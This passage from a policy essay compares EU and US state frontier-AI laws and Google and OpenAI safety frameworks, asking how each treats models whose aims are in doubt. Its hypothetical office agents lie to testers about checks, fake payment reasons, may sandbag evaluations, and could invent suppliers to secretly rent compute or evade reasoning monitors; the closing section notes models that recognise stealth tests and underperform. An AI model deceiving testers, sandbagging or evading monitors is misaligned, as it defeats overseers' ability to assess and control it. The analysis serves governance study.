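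The state laws don't mention distillation. They count the compute a developer uses to modify "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is arguably a new model. On that reading, a large company could train a frontier model, distil it and sell the distilled model without publishing a transparency report on it, even if it had learned deception from the frontier model.

### Why legislators chose compute

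Legislators use the number of training operations as an indirect measure of danger because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because it identifies the companies at the front of the field. The European Commission (2024) said the threshold of 10^25 operations was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies. California's legislature wanted to keep up with the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

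Compute separates these groups well because it costs so much. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million. Training Agent C, at 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $1.4 million, which a firm with a few million dollars in revenue might just be able to afford.

A developer can also work out a model's training compute in advance. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Compute does fairly well on all three criteria, while a test based on a model's aims would do badly because nobody can examine those aims before the model exists.

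One criticism of compute thresholds is that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Agents A and B fall on the same side of every threshold, though B is far more capable. Training compute would also barely distinguish the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data from those they trained on unfiltered data. It also leaves out what happens after training, such as how long a model may work on a problem or which tools it has.

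Training compute is an even worse guide to a model's aims than to its capabilities. A model that deceived its testers could have been trained with exactly as much compute as one with no record of deception.

A fixed compute threshold will also become a worse way to identify frontier models over time. Only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 FLOP, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed fell threefold each year, abilities that take 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The law would then cover many ordinary models and miss some whose abilities would be exceptional today.

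Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds are only an easy first filter. The filter can include models that aren't dangerous, because the developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP assesses the danger later. The filter also has an advantage over ability tests for agents like B and C, because a model with strong situational awareness might hide what it can do during a test, but it can't change how much computation its developer used to train it.

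This reply is convincing for models that a law covers unnecessarily, because their developers do some extra paperwork and, in Europe, can contest the presumption. It is much less convincing for models that a law wrongly excludes, because no later assessment will correct the mistake. The European Commission can at least designate a model that falls below the threshold. The states have no equivalent power, and California's legislature conceded in its law's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

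Letting officials choose which models a rule covers also has drawbacks. A recent executive order from the Trump administration, which sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, has no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models, according to Mondaq. Such a rule could cover Agent C, but C's developer couldn't know in advance whether it would.

### Regulating the developer instead

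In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the trigger should instead be a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, and that the duties should apply to the company as a whole. Regulators could then examine how a developer protects its secrets or uses unreleased models internally, without first showing that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

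The state laws are already partly entity-based, since a company's revenue affects its duties. But a company must first train a frontier model, and the framework it then publishes has to cover only its frontier models. Under a fully entity-based rule, the large company behind A and B would also have duties covering its smaller models, including the distilled student. It couldn't avoid those duties by keeping each model just under 10^26 FLOP.

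Regulating whole companies rather than individual models would be an improvement when a model's aims are in doubt. A company's investigators often need to examine several models at once to explain strange behaviour. If models A and B both gave false reasons for payments, the cause might be a training method the company uses for all its models. A regulator with authority over the whole company could require it to investigate unexplained deception in any of them. A rule for individual models might not cover the smaller ones, where the cause could be easier to find.

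Under the proposal, doubts about a model's alignment still wouldn't determine whether a law applies. The law would cover a company that spent enough even if its models behaved perfectly, and would leave out the small firm behind C however often C lied. C is probably the hardest case for entity-based regulation, because the danger comes from a company that looks unimportant. If abilities like B's become cheap to develop, there will be more such companies, and a regulator would need a way to cover individual models too.

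### Which of the three agents the laws cover

The table's entries hold if the developers sell the agents in Europe and all three states. The table also includes a version of B from the small firm and a version of C from the large company. For Europe, "covered" means subject to the rules on systemic risk.

| Agent | EU | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Covered, though the developer could contest it | Covered, with the duties of a large developer |
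| B | Covered | Covered, with the duties of a large developer |
| C | Not presumed covered; Commission could designate it | Not covered |
| B from the small firm | Covered | Covered, with fewer duties |
| C from the large company | Not presumed covered; Commission could designate it | Not covered, though the company's frontier models are |

If a different company had developed B, the laws would still cover it everywhere, but the developer's duties in the three states would be reduced. The state laws don't cover C, whichever company makes it. C was trained with enough computation to count as a general-purpose model in Europe, so its developer has the lighter duties there. If B's abilities match those of the most advanced models, so do C's, and the Commission would have a good case for designating C.

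An otherwise identical version of each agent that did not deceive would get the same result in every row. The deception might affect only how the Commission uses its discretion, since officials may look sooner at a model that someone has caught deceiving. To designate C, they would still have to show that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

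## What the laws ask about loss of control once a model is covered

A model's aims affect some of what its developer must do once a law covers the model, but not whether the law covers it. In Europe, the developer has to assess the risk of losing control of the model before selling it. In California, and soon in New York and Illinois, a large developer has to publish its approach to a narrower version of that risk. In all four places, the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

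### The legal force of the European Code

The AI Act states the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk only in general terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, from July 2025, provides the detail. The AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits the Code with turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

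The European Commission (2025) lists the signatories. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

### From a list of risks to a decision

Suppose the company behind Agents A and B has signed and wants to sell both agents in Europe. It starts by identifying each model's risks. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Samwald and colleagues name misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control. The company must therefore assess this risk even if its agents know nothing about weapons.

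Next, the company considers what might give rise to each risk, including ten kinds of propensity. One is a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to deceive. Another entry includes both power-seeking and "harmful resistance to goal modification", so resistance to retraining apparently counts only if it is harmful. Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. An office agent that gives a false reason for a payment seems to fit this definition.

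The company might still dispute whether its agents are deceptive in the Code's sense, because the glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and A and B misled their testers only in some runs. But the list of propensities isn't exhaustive, so the company would have to consider what happened even if it won this argument. If the agents did count as deceptive, that wouldn't in itself make the risk unacceptable, because the propensities are only things for developers to consider.

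The company then has to write scenarios in which people lose control of the model, and test how likely they are. In one scenario, Agent B might invent a supplier, pay it for several months and use the money to rent computers without the customer's knowledge. When testing propensities as well as capabilities, testers must use methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving them, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use, so a questionnaire about honesty wouldn't be enough for an agent that will have an email account and authority to make payments.

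Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company looks for qualified ones and can't find any, or can show that the model is as safe as an earlier one. They should have adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. So the Code would probably delay the release of both agents by some weeks, though it would also delay their twins with clean test records. Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm, and the estimate can be as rough as "moderate".

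The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers that the developer has defined. For some risks, a developer can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for loss of control and the other three risks that every signatory must assess. Tiers must be based on capabilities and can also include propensities. A developer therefore can't base its criteria for loss of control on a model's aims alone, even though this risk probably depends on aims more than the other three do.

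The required safety margin has to allow for tests that understate what a model can do. Suppose the company decides that a model able to complete 40% of a set of week-long office tasks is too risky to sell without close supervision. If earlier tests understated models' abilities by up to 10 percentage points, the company might lower the limit to 30%, and Agent A, which completes 25%, would still pass.

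But A has misled its testers before, so it may have underperformed on purpose. If the company doubled the margin to 20 points for this reason, the limit would fall to 20% and A would fail, while the model with the same score but no record of misleading testers would pass. However, the company chooses the margin and could decide that A's poor stealth makes deliberate underperformance unlikely.

If the company judges a risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it can't go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It must settle those criteria at least two weeks before release, which makes it harder to tailor them to a disappointing result. It can update them later if it records how and why.

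The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, doesn't have to approve the decision in advance. It receives a full report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has received an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith. The full report must justify the decision and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, along with any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. Officials would therefore probably see the runs in which A and B deceived their testers.

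Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. But a quick recall seems unlikely when nobody has been harmed and the developer itself can't explain the evidence.

### Models as safe as earlier ones

The Code allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have been through the full process or have gone on the market before the Code was published. A developer that uses this route for a risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the route covers every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to send the AI Office the updated reports otherwise due every six months for its most capable models.

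Agent A, a mediocre assistant, looks like a good candidate. To qualify, it would have to score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company would also have to foresee no materially different way the risk could arise, and know of no difference between the models' propensities that could materially increase it.

If the earlier model had a clean record, A's unexplained deception would be a known difference, and the company would struggle to argue that it didn't matter. A's twin, which showed no such deception, could use the lighter process. This is probably the clearest case in the four laws where doubt about a model's aims, short of proof, changes what the developer must do.

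The effect is smaller if the earlier model also deceived its testers, because the two models may then not differ in this respect. The company would also have to consider whether the earlier model was a suitable comparison, which it is not if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A few unexplained lies may not be enough to meet that standard. As deception becomes common among older models, new models will pass this comparison more easily.

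### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 covers loss of control only when the possible damage is very large. In the text reproduced by AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that either kills or seriously injures over 50 people or costs owners upwards of $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The model must also be doing one of the following:

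- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An office agent could do the last of these without any knowledge of weapons. It could also commit theft by paying invoices it knew to be false, because theft for this purpose includes theft by false pretence.

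The $1 billion floor is harder to reach. If copies of Agent B stole $40,000 from each of 20,000 businesses, the total would be $800 million, which is too little. With 30,000 businesses it would be $1.2 billion, but that is enough only if the thefts count as a single incident, and the law doesn't define an incident. Thefts by copies that had coordinated might count as one, but if each theft is separate, the largest incident is $40,000. Europe's Code has no comparable floor, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk in every case.

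A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer sets thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. Neither subject includes the model's aims, so a developer could comply by assessing how well a model can conceal a theft without assessing whether the model is inclined to steal.

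The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This is the required subject closest to misalignment, and it applies whether or not the model has reached a capability threshold. The developer must also send summaries of any assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public can't demand to see them. If the company ran Agent B in its own accounts department, it would have to consider whether B might evade its supervisors. The framework doesn't have to address B's work in customers' offices in equally specific terms.

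The developer mustn't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages it, including in the summaries of risk assessments that it publishes by the time of release. If the company had relied on A's honesty to argue that the risk was low, and wrote that testers had found no sign of deception, it would probably break this rule. It could lawfully write the same sentence about A's clean twin. A company could also comply by not mentioning deception, as long as the omission didn't make the rest of its report misleading.

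### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and nearly the same list of subjects for the framework. In the text from the New York State Senate, the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York's attorney general can also seek a penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

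From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contact details, so a company could easily file one without knowing anything about its model's aims.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules to implement the act. These could include further reporting or publication requirements, so the office might ask developers to report unexplained deception found in testing. It's less clear whether the office could make them keep a model off the market because of such deception.

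New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 with a stronger rule, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the version she signed in March 2026 did not include the ban.

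From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the law's most significant difference, since neither California nor New York requires an audit. Under the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

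The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework requirements. If B's developer had promised to test for deception and hadn't, a good auditor should find out. But if the framework didn't mention deception, or allowed the release of a model that had deceived its testers, the developer could pass the audit even if B's behaviour was still unexplained. The auditor can recommend better ways to comply with the law, but has no duty to judge whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough.

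### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

All four laws have the same weakness. A developer may have to assess loss of control very carefully and still be free to choose a threshold that its model won't reach. The European Code gave developers more of this freedom as drafting went on. LexisNexis reported that the March 2025 draft removed key performance indicators to give developers more flexibility, and that developers would define the criteria for judging a risk acceptable. METR (2025) later published a framework template, based mainly on the Code, with example wording and placeholder sections.

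Three hypothetical developers set different criteria for loss of control. Each has trained the same four models: A, B and a clean twin of each.

| The developer holds a model back if it can ... | A | A's clean twin | B | B's clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy itself to outside servers and run there for a month | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| get round basic oversight unnoticed | Release | Release | Hold | Hold |
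| get round basic oversight unnoticed, or do a day's office work alone and has deceived testers for unknown reasons | Hold | Release | Hold | Hold |

All three developers would probably satisfy the American laws, which require a developer to describe its thresholds but don't set a minimum standard for them. In Europe, the developer in the top row would have more trouble because it would have to justify its criteria to the AI Office. Officials could reply that an agent might escape control in an office without copying itself to another server. The developer in the middle row could probably satisfy the Code, even though A's deception wouldn't affect the developer's decision.

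The state laws also give developers a reason to avoid the rule in the bottom row. New York can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise about deception creates a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. All three state laws give a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reason for it, so a company that regretted such a promise could apparently loosen its threshold, release A and publish the new framework a few weeks later.

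Publishing frameworks still has some value. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, and a developer that obviously set a threshold to suit itself might be embarrassed into changing it. An employee who sees the company ignore its framework can point to the specific promise it broke. But these pressures depend on outsiders understanding the thresholds, and they are better at getting a company to keep its promises than at getting it to strengthen weak ones.

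### Whether the evidence is ready for a legal limit

Defenders of this approach can argue that legislators don't know enough about measuring a model's aims to do better. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective safety methods an evolving challenge, and they require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations. That requirement tightens as methods improve, whereas a number written into law in 2025 could now be obsolete. Illinois has a similar problem with its auditors, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives people time to build the expertise the audits will need.

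Suppose, for example, that a law banned any agent that deceived its testers in more than 1% of runs. Agent A deceives them in 4% of runs on difficult tasks, where it has an incentive to hide its failures, and in 0.2% on easy ones. If half the tests are difficult, its overall rate is 2.1% and the law bans it. If only a tenth are difficult, the rate is 0.58% and A passes. The legislature would therefore have to specify the tests as well as the limit, and developers could then train their models to do well on those tests.

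This is a strong case against a fixed number, and probably against any detailed definition of an aligned model, but a weaker case for letting developers decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can measure aims reliably, more models will finish testing with their aims in doubt, so rules for what happens to those models become more important. Legislators could require each developer to state which findings about a model's aims would make it delay a release, and leave the choice of findings to the developer. The European Code comes close to this by requiring developers to report the conditions that would undermine their justification for going ahead.

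Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but they apply it to identifying risks, by having developers consider where current trends in adoption and research might lead. They don't require a model with doubtful aims to be treated as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. The closest equivalent is the required safety margin, and the developer chooses its size.

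### What the developers of the three agents would have to do

The table assumes that the large company has signed the European Code and that each agent is on sale in all four places.

| Agent | European Union | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assess loss of control, test propensities, use outside evaluators, report to the AI Office | Publish and follow a framework, publish summaries of risk assessments | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement; framework and audit duties in Illinois from 2028 |
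| B | Same as A, but B's stealth and autonomy are more likely to reach a high tier | Same as A | Same as A |
| C | Light duties for general-purpose models; if the Commission designates C, duties like B's with less detailed reporting | None | None |

Under none of the laws does doubt about an agent's aims automatically bar the release of any of the three agents. In Europe, the company must hold back A or B if the risk is unacceptable under its own criteria, and the Commission can intervene if it disagrees with the company's judgment. In the three states, the company would have to hold an agent back only if its published framework committed it to that. The small firm can sell C everywhere unless the Commission designates C, and even then the sale would be blocked only if C failed the firm's own criteria or the Commission intervened.

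The developers of the clean twins would have nearly the same duties. In Europe, A's deception could disqualify its developer from the lighter process and justify a wider safety margin. If the developer had included propensities in its criteria, it might also have to withhold A from release. In the states, the deception would mainly limit what the company could truthfully publish, unless its framework made deception a reason to delay release.

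## Company thresholds for autonomy, stealth and situational awareness

The laws let developers write their own thresholds for loss of control, so the laws' effect depends heavily on what the largest companies have written. Google and OpenAI both worry about models that might work against the people supervising them, and both define their thresholds by a list of abilities. A model reaches these thresholds if it can escape notice or work alone for a long time, whether or not it has tended to misuse those abilities.

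### Google's instrumental reasoning levels

Google's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for autonomy. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, dropped it and added an exploratory section on "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control over them. Google tried to identify the point at which a model would first be able to do this, but took no position on how likely it was to happen.

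Google defined two levels of instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. A model reached level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's remedy was an automated monitor that would read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. A model reached level 2 if Google couldn't rule out the danger even with the monitor running, and Google had no remedy yet for that level.

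Under version 2.0, a developer should also be able to show before deployment either that the model was below level 1, and so couldn't do much to undermine control, or that the developer's monitor would catch the model. The developer had to support the second argument with a control evaluation, in which testers attack the safeguards as a hostile model might. If neither argument worked, Google would treat the model as having reached level 2.

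These arguments had to hold even if the model was trying to undermine human control. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb made a similar worst-case assumption, with a similar effect. Under the assumption here, an agent that has lied to its testers needs the same monitor as an otherwise identical agent with a clean record.

Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept the two levels in almost the same words but weakened the text around them. Google called the section "illustrative only" and the monitor "one possible mitigation". It removed the two arguments a developer should be able to make and set no criteria for accepting the risk. In late 2025, a model could therefore have reached level 2 without failing any of Google's written release conditions for misalignment.

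### The level Google adopted in 2026

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, made the first of these levels part of its ordinary process and renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. The test is still whether Google can rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Tracked levels cover abilities that could lead to significant harm, while Google's "critical" levels are for severe harm.

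| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the misalignment levels | Exploratory | Illustrative only | Part of the normal process |
| Levels | Two, for instrumental reasoning | The same two | One for stealth and situational awareness, then two for AI research |
| Response | Monitor the model's reasoning at level 1; none known at level 2 | Much the same, as an illustration | Safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
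| Use of evidence about propensities | None; assume the model is hostile | None in the misalignment section | Can strengthen, weaken or remove the need for safeguards |

The old level 2 has disappeared. Both critical levels above the stealth level are about AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially, and the second if it can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. So a model that can't do AI research will never get past the stealth level, however good it is at evading monitors.

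Agent B is a model of this kind, because its expertise excludes software. Under version 2.0, B might have reached the level for which Google admitted it had no answer. Under version 3.1, B reaches only the lower of the two kinds of level, which has lighter requirements. Google must assess B's residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, but it doesn't have to write a safety case. Only the critical levels have alert thresholds, which are meant to give Google warning that a model is getting close to a level.

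### How Google decides whether a model is acceptable

Once a model has been tested, Google's rule for misalignment comes down to three questions:

1. Has the model reached the stealth level? If it hasn't reached this or any other level, Google deems the risk acceptable.
2. If it has, is it "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm through misalignment would require? If so, it needs no further deployment safeguards for this risk.
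3. If Google can't say that, have safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level?

For a model that reaches the stealth level, Google must also be satisfied that its security is adequate, for instance against theft. The second and third questions apply to external release and to high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, but not to further development.

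Google uses the inability argument. It would deem Agent A acceptable at the first question because A's stealth is poor, without considering why A lied. A's clean twin, which did not lie, would get the same answer.

B does reach the second question, and its unexplained deception makes it very hard to answer yes. B's developer would therefore have to rely on safeguards, while the developer of its clean twin might not. The deception could also affect how strong the safeguards must be, because Google considers a model's propensities and any related incidents when it assesses residual risk. Evidence about a model's aims therefore matters only above the stealth level, where it can count for or against the model.

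In Google's defence, the framework covers only the most serious risks. A would also go through the company's other safety practices, which Google says may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework requires. Google also considers propensities when it decides which areas of risk the framework should cover. But it hasn't committed to any specific response when a weak model deceives its testers.

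The same gap affects updates. After a model's first release, Google repeats the full capability assessment only if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and only if the change could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Suppose A's developer retrains it to write politer emails, and the new version lies about its checks twice as often. Under Google's rule, it wouldn't need a new assessment because its abilities haven't improved.

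When Google assesses misuse, it considers what other companies' models can already do, because a terrorist refused by one model may use another. It leaves this factor out when assessing whether safeguards against misalignment are good enough. This difference seems clearly right, because an office agent that steals from its employer adds to the total harm however many rival agents are stealing elsewhere.

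### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

OpenAI gave autonomy less weight as a trigger when it rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It split the previous version's single "Model Autonomy" category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" (roughly, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources) became research categories, which OpenAI studies but which have no thresholds of their own.

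OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm;
- testers can measure the ability;
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- the harm wasn't achievable in the same way with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

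False payments by an office agent would probably fail the last three criteria. A dishonest bookkeeper could already make them in 2021, the losses from one agent would be far too small to count as severe, and a bank can sometimes reverse them. A very large number of agents might cause severe damage, but it would probably build up slowly. Therefore, even before anyone has tested Agents A and B, the criteria exclude most of what they could do wrong.

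In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi strongly disliked the demotion of the two autonomy categories. He agreed that they were distinct threats, but thought the claim that they were too immature to track was clearly false. In his view, autonomy was improving quickly, and he took a report that week on a new benchmark, RepliBench, as a sign that models were already close to replicating themselves.

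Sandbagging, another research category, is a model's ability and propensity to perform very differently in safety tests than in real use. If OpenAI finds it, the suggested response is to test in a way that overcomes it, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. This is one of the few places where a suspicion about a model's behaviour could change the assessment of its abilities.

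Findings in the research categories, though, mostly have no direct effect on release. They go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend changes to the company's practices or to the framework. If testers found that B could undermine its safeguards, the group might propose a new rule for future models while B went on sale. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new categories but raises concerns that models might undermine safeguards unnoticed and that OpenAI had no real plan for this. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that the framework doesn't guarantee any mitigation practices.

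### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, but this requirement turned out to be ambiguous. The table row that sets it out also describes the risk that such a model could get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring, which "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could damage OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

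In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether the High cyber rating of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was enough to require those safeguards. On a broad reading, the rating was enough, because the requirement itself contains no condition about autonomy. On a narrow reading, the model also had to have long-range autonomy, because the safeguards are meant to address the risk from high cyber capability and long-range autonomy together.

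The wording could confuse even careful readers. Ten months earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had added the word "probably" when summarising the requirement.

The narrow reading explains why the table mentions autonomy at all. But the broad one fits better with another part of the framework, which lists five claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. The first claim is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. If only models with long-range autonomy needed the safeguards, OpenAI could hardly ever use this claim.

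It also means that the two readings differ in fewer cases than they might seem to.

| What tests show about long-range autonomy | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| The model lacks it | Requirement met by showing this | No requirement |
| The tests are inconclusive | Safeguards required | No requirement, though OpenAI could add safeguards as a precaution |

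The two readings differ much in practice only when tests are inconclusive (the bottom row), but that is quite likely, because OpenAI uses research categories partly for abilities that it can't yet measure rigorously. The broad reading requires OpenAI to show that a model lacks autonomy, while the narrow reading lets it proceed until somebody shows that the model has it. I think the broad reading fits the text better and is much safer, but OpenAI could have made either reading clear with one more sentence.

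Agent B can work alone for weeks but has no cyber capability, so neither reading requires anything for it.

### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* has thresholds that B would meet. It describes three tiers of loss-of-control risk, each based on both how well a model works and how well it can deceive.

| Tier | Work | Awareness and deception |
|---|---|---|
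| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Basic situational awareness when testers draw it out; deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly equal to an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the best experts at most complex projects, and works alone for extended periods | So aware and stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

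Combining stealth and the ability to do expert work in one tier makes some sense. An agent that can hide its actions but can't do much can cause only limited harm, and one that does expert work but hides badly will probably be caught. But the two abilities needn't develop together. An agent that could do weeks of expert work but was easy to monitor would match tier 2 in one column and tier 1 in the other, and OpenAI doesn't explain which tier it would belong to. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, so it may clarify this later.

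The tiers also have no place for a weak model that deceives people unprompted, as Agent A did. Its abilities match tier 1, but tier 1 describes deception that happens when testers push a model towards it, and nobody asked A to lie about its checks. Because the tiers describe what a model can do, the same ability to deceive gets the same tier whether the model uses it once in a thousand tasks or once in three.

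It's also unclear what follows from being in a tier, because OpenAI doesn't list safeguards for each tier or name one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. It reviews the tiers, adds a safety margin and considers the scale and probability of harm that would remain after safeguards. If that risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. B's lies could matter here because they make harm more probable, but OpenAI doesn't say how much weight to give them.

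OpenAI's approach to updates is a little broader than Google's. OpenAI says it may run a lighter evaluation, but does not commit to one, when it has reason to believe that a model's "risk profile" has materially changed. A rise in deception could count as such a change even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the *Preparedness Framework* again. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early tests had suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework and covers both training and deployment. eWeek described the plan as rewriting the whole rulebook.

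No new version seems to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI was still using the old levels in the autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model with Critical cyber capability. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers.

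The April 2025 text is awkward to apply to these models. OpenAI committed to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it announced stronger safeguards for Astra in a blog post. These may well be stricter than anything the old framework required, but an outsider can't easily tell which of the company's statements are commitments and which only describe its current practice.

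The safeguards that OpenAI described in August are still mostly triggered by capability. One requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This rule could cover an agent like B because it depends on general capability, not on a dangerous speciality.

In the monitoring system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm. If any doubt remains, they are expected to pause the activity.

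So an unexplained action during training can stop work within half an hour, while unexplained deception in B's test record wouldn't reach any threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. The difference is partly reasonable, because pausing one run for an afternoon causes little disruption and investigators have a specific event to look at. Withholding a finished model is far more disruptive, and nobody knows how long it would take to explain B's lies.

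### Testing what a model could hide

Stealth thresholds are easier to apply than judgements about a model's aims, because testers can tell a model to be stealthy and see whether it succeeds. They might instruct B to slip an unauthorised payment into a batch of 200 real ones, then check whether a monitor notices. The result is fairly easy to interpret, and testers don't have to decide whether B would do this unasked. If B keeps failing against a good monitor, its developer has a reason to sell it with that monitor, even though B's earlier lies are still unexplained.

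Like other ability tests, a stealth test works only if the model does its best. If 100 models can all evade a monitor, but ten of them recognise the test and deliberately do badly, only the other 90 would reach a stealth threshold. The developer would then put extra safeguards on those 90 and release, without those safeguards, the ten that had hidden their ability.

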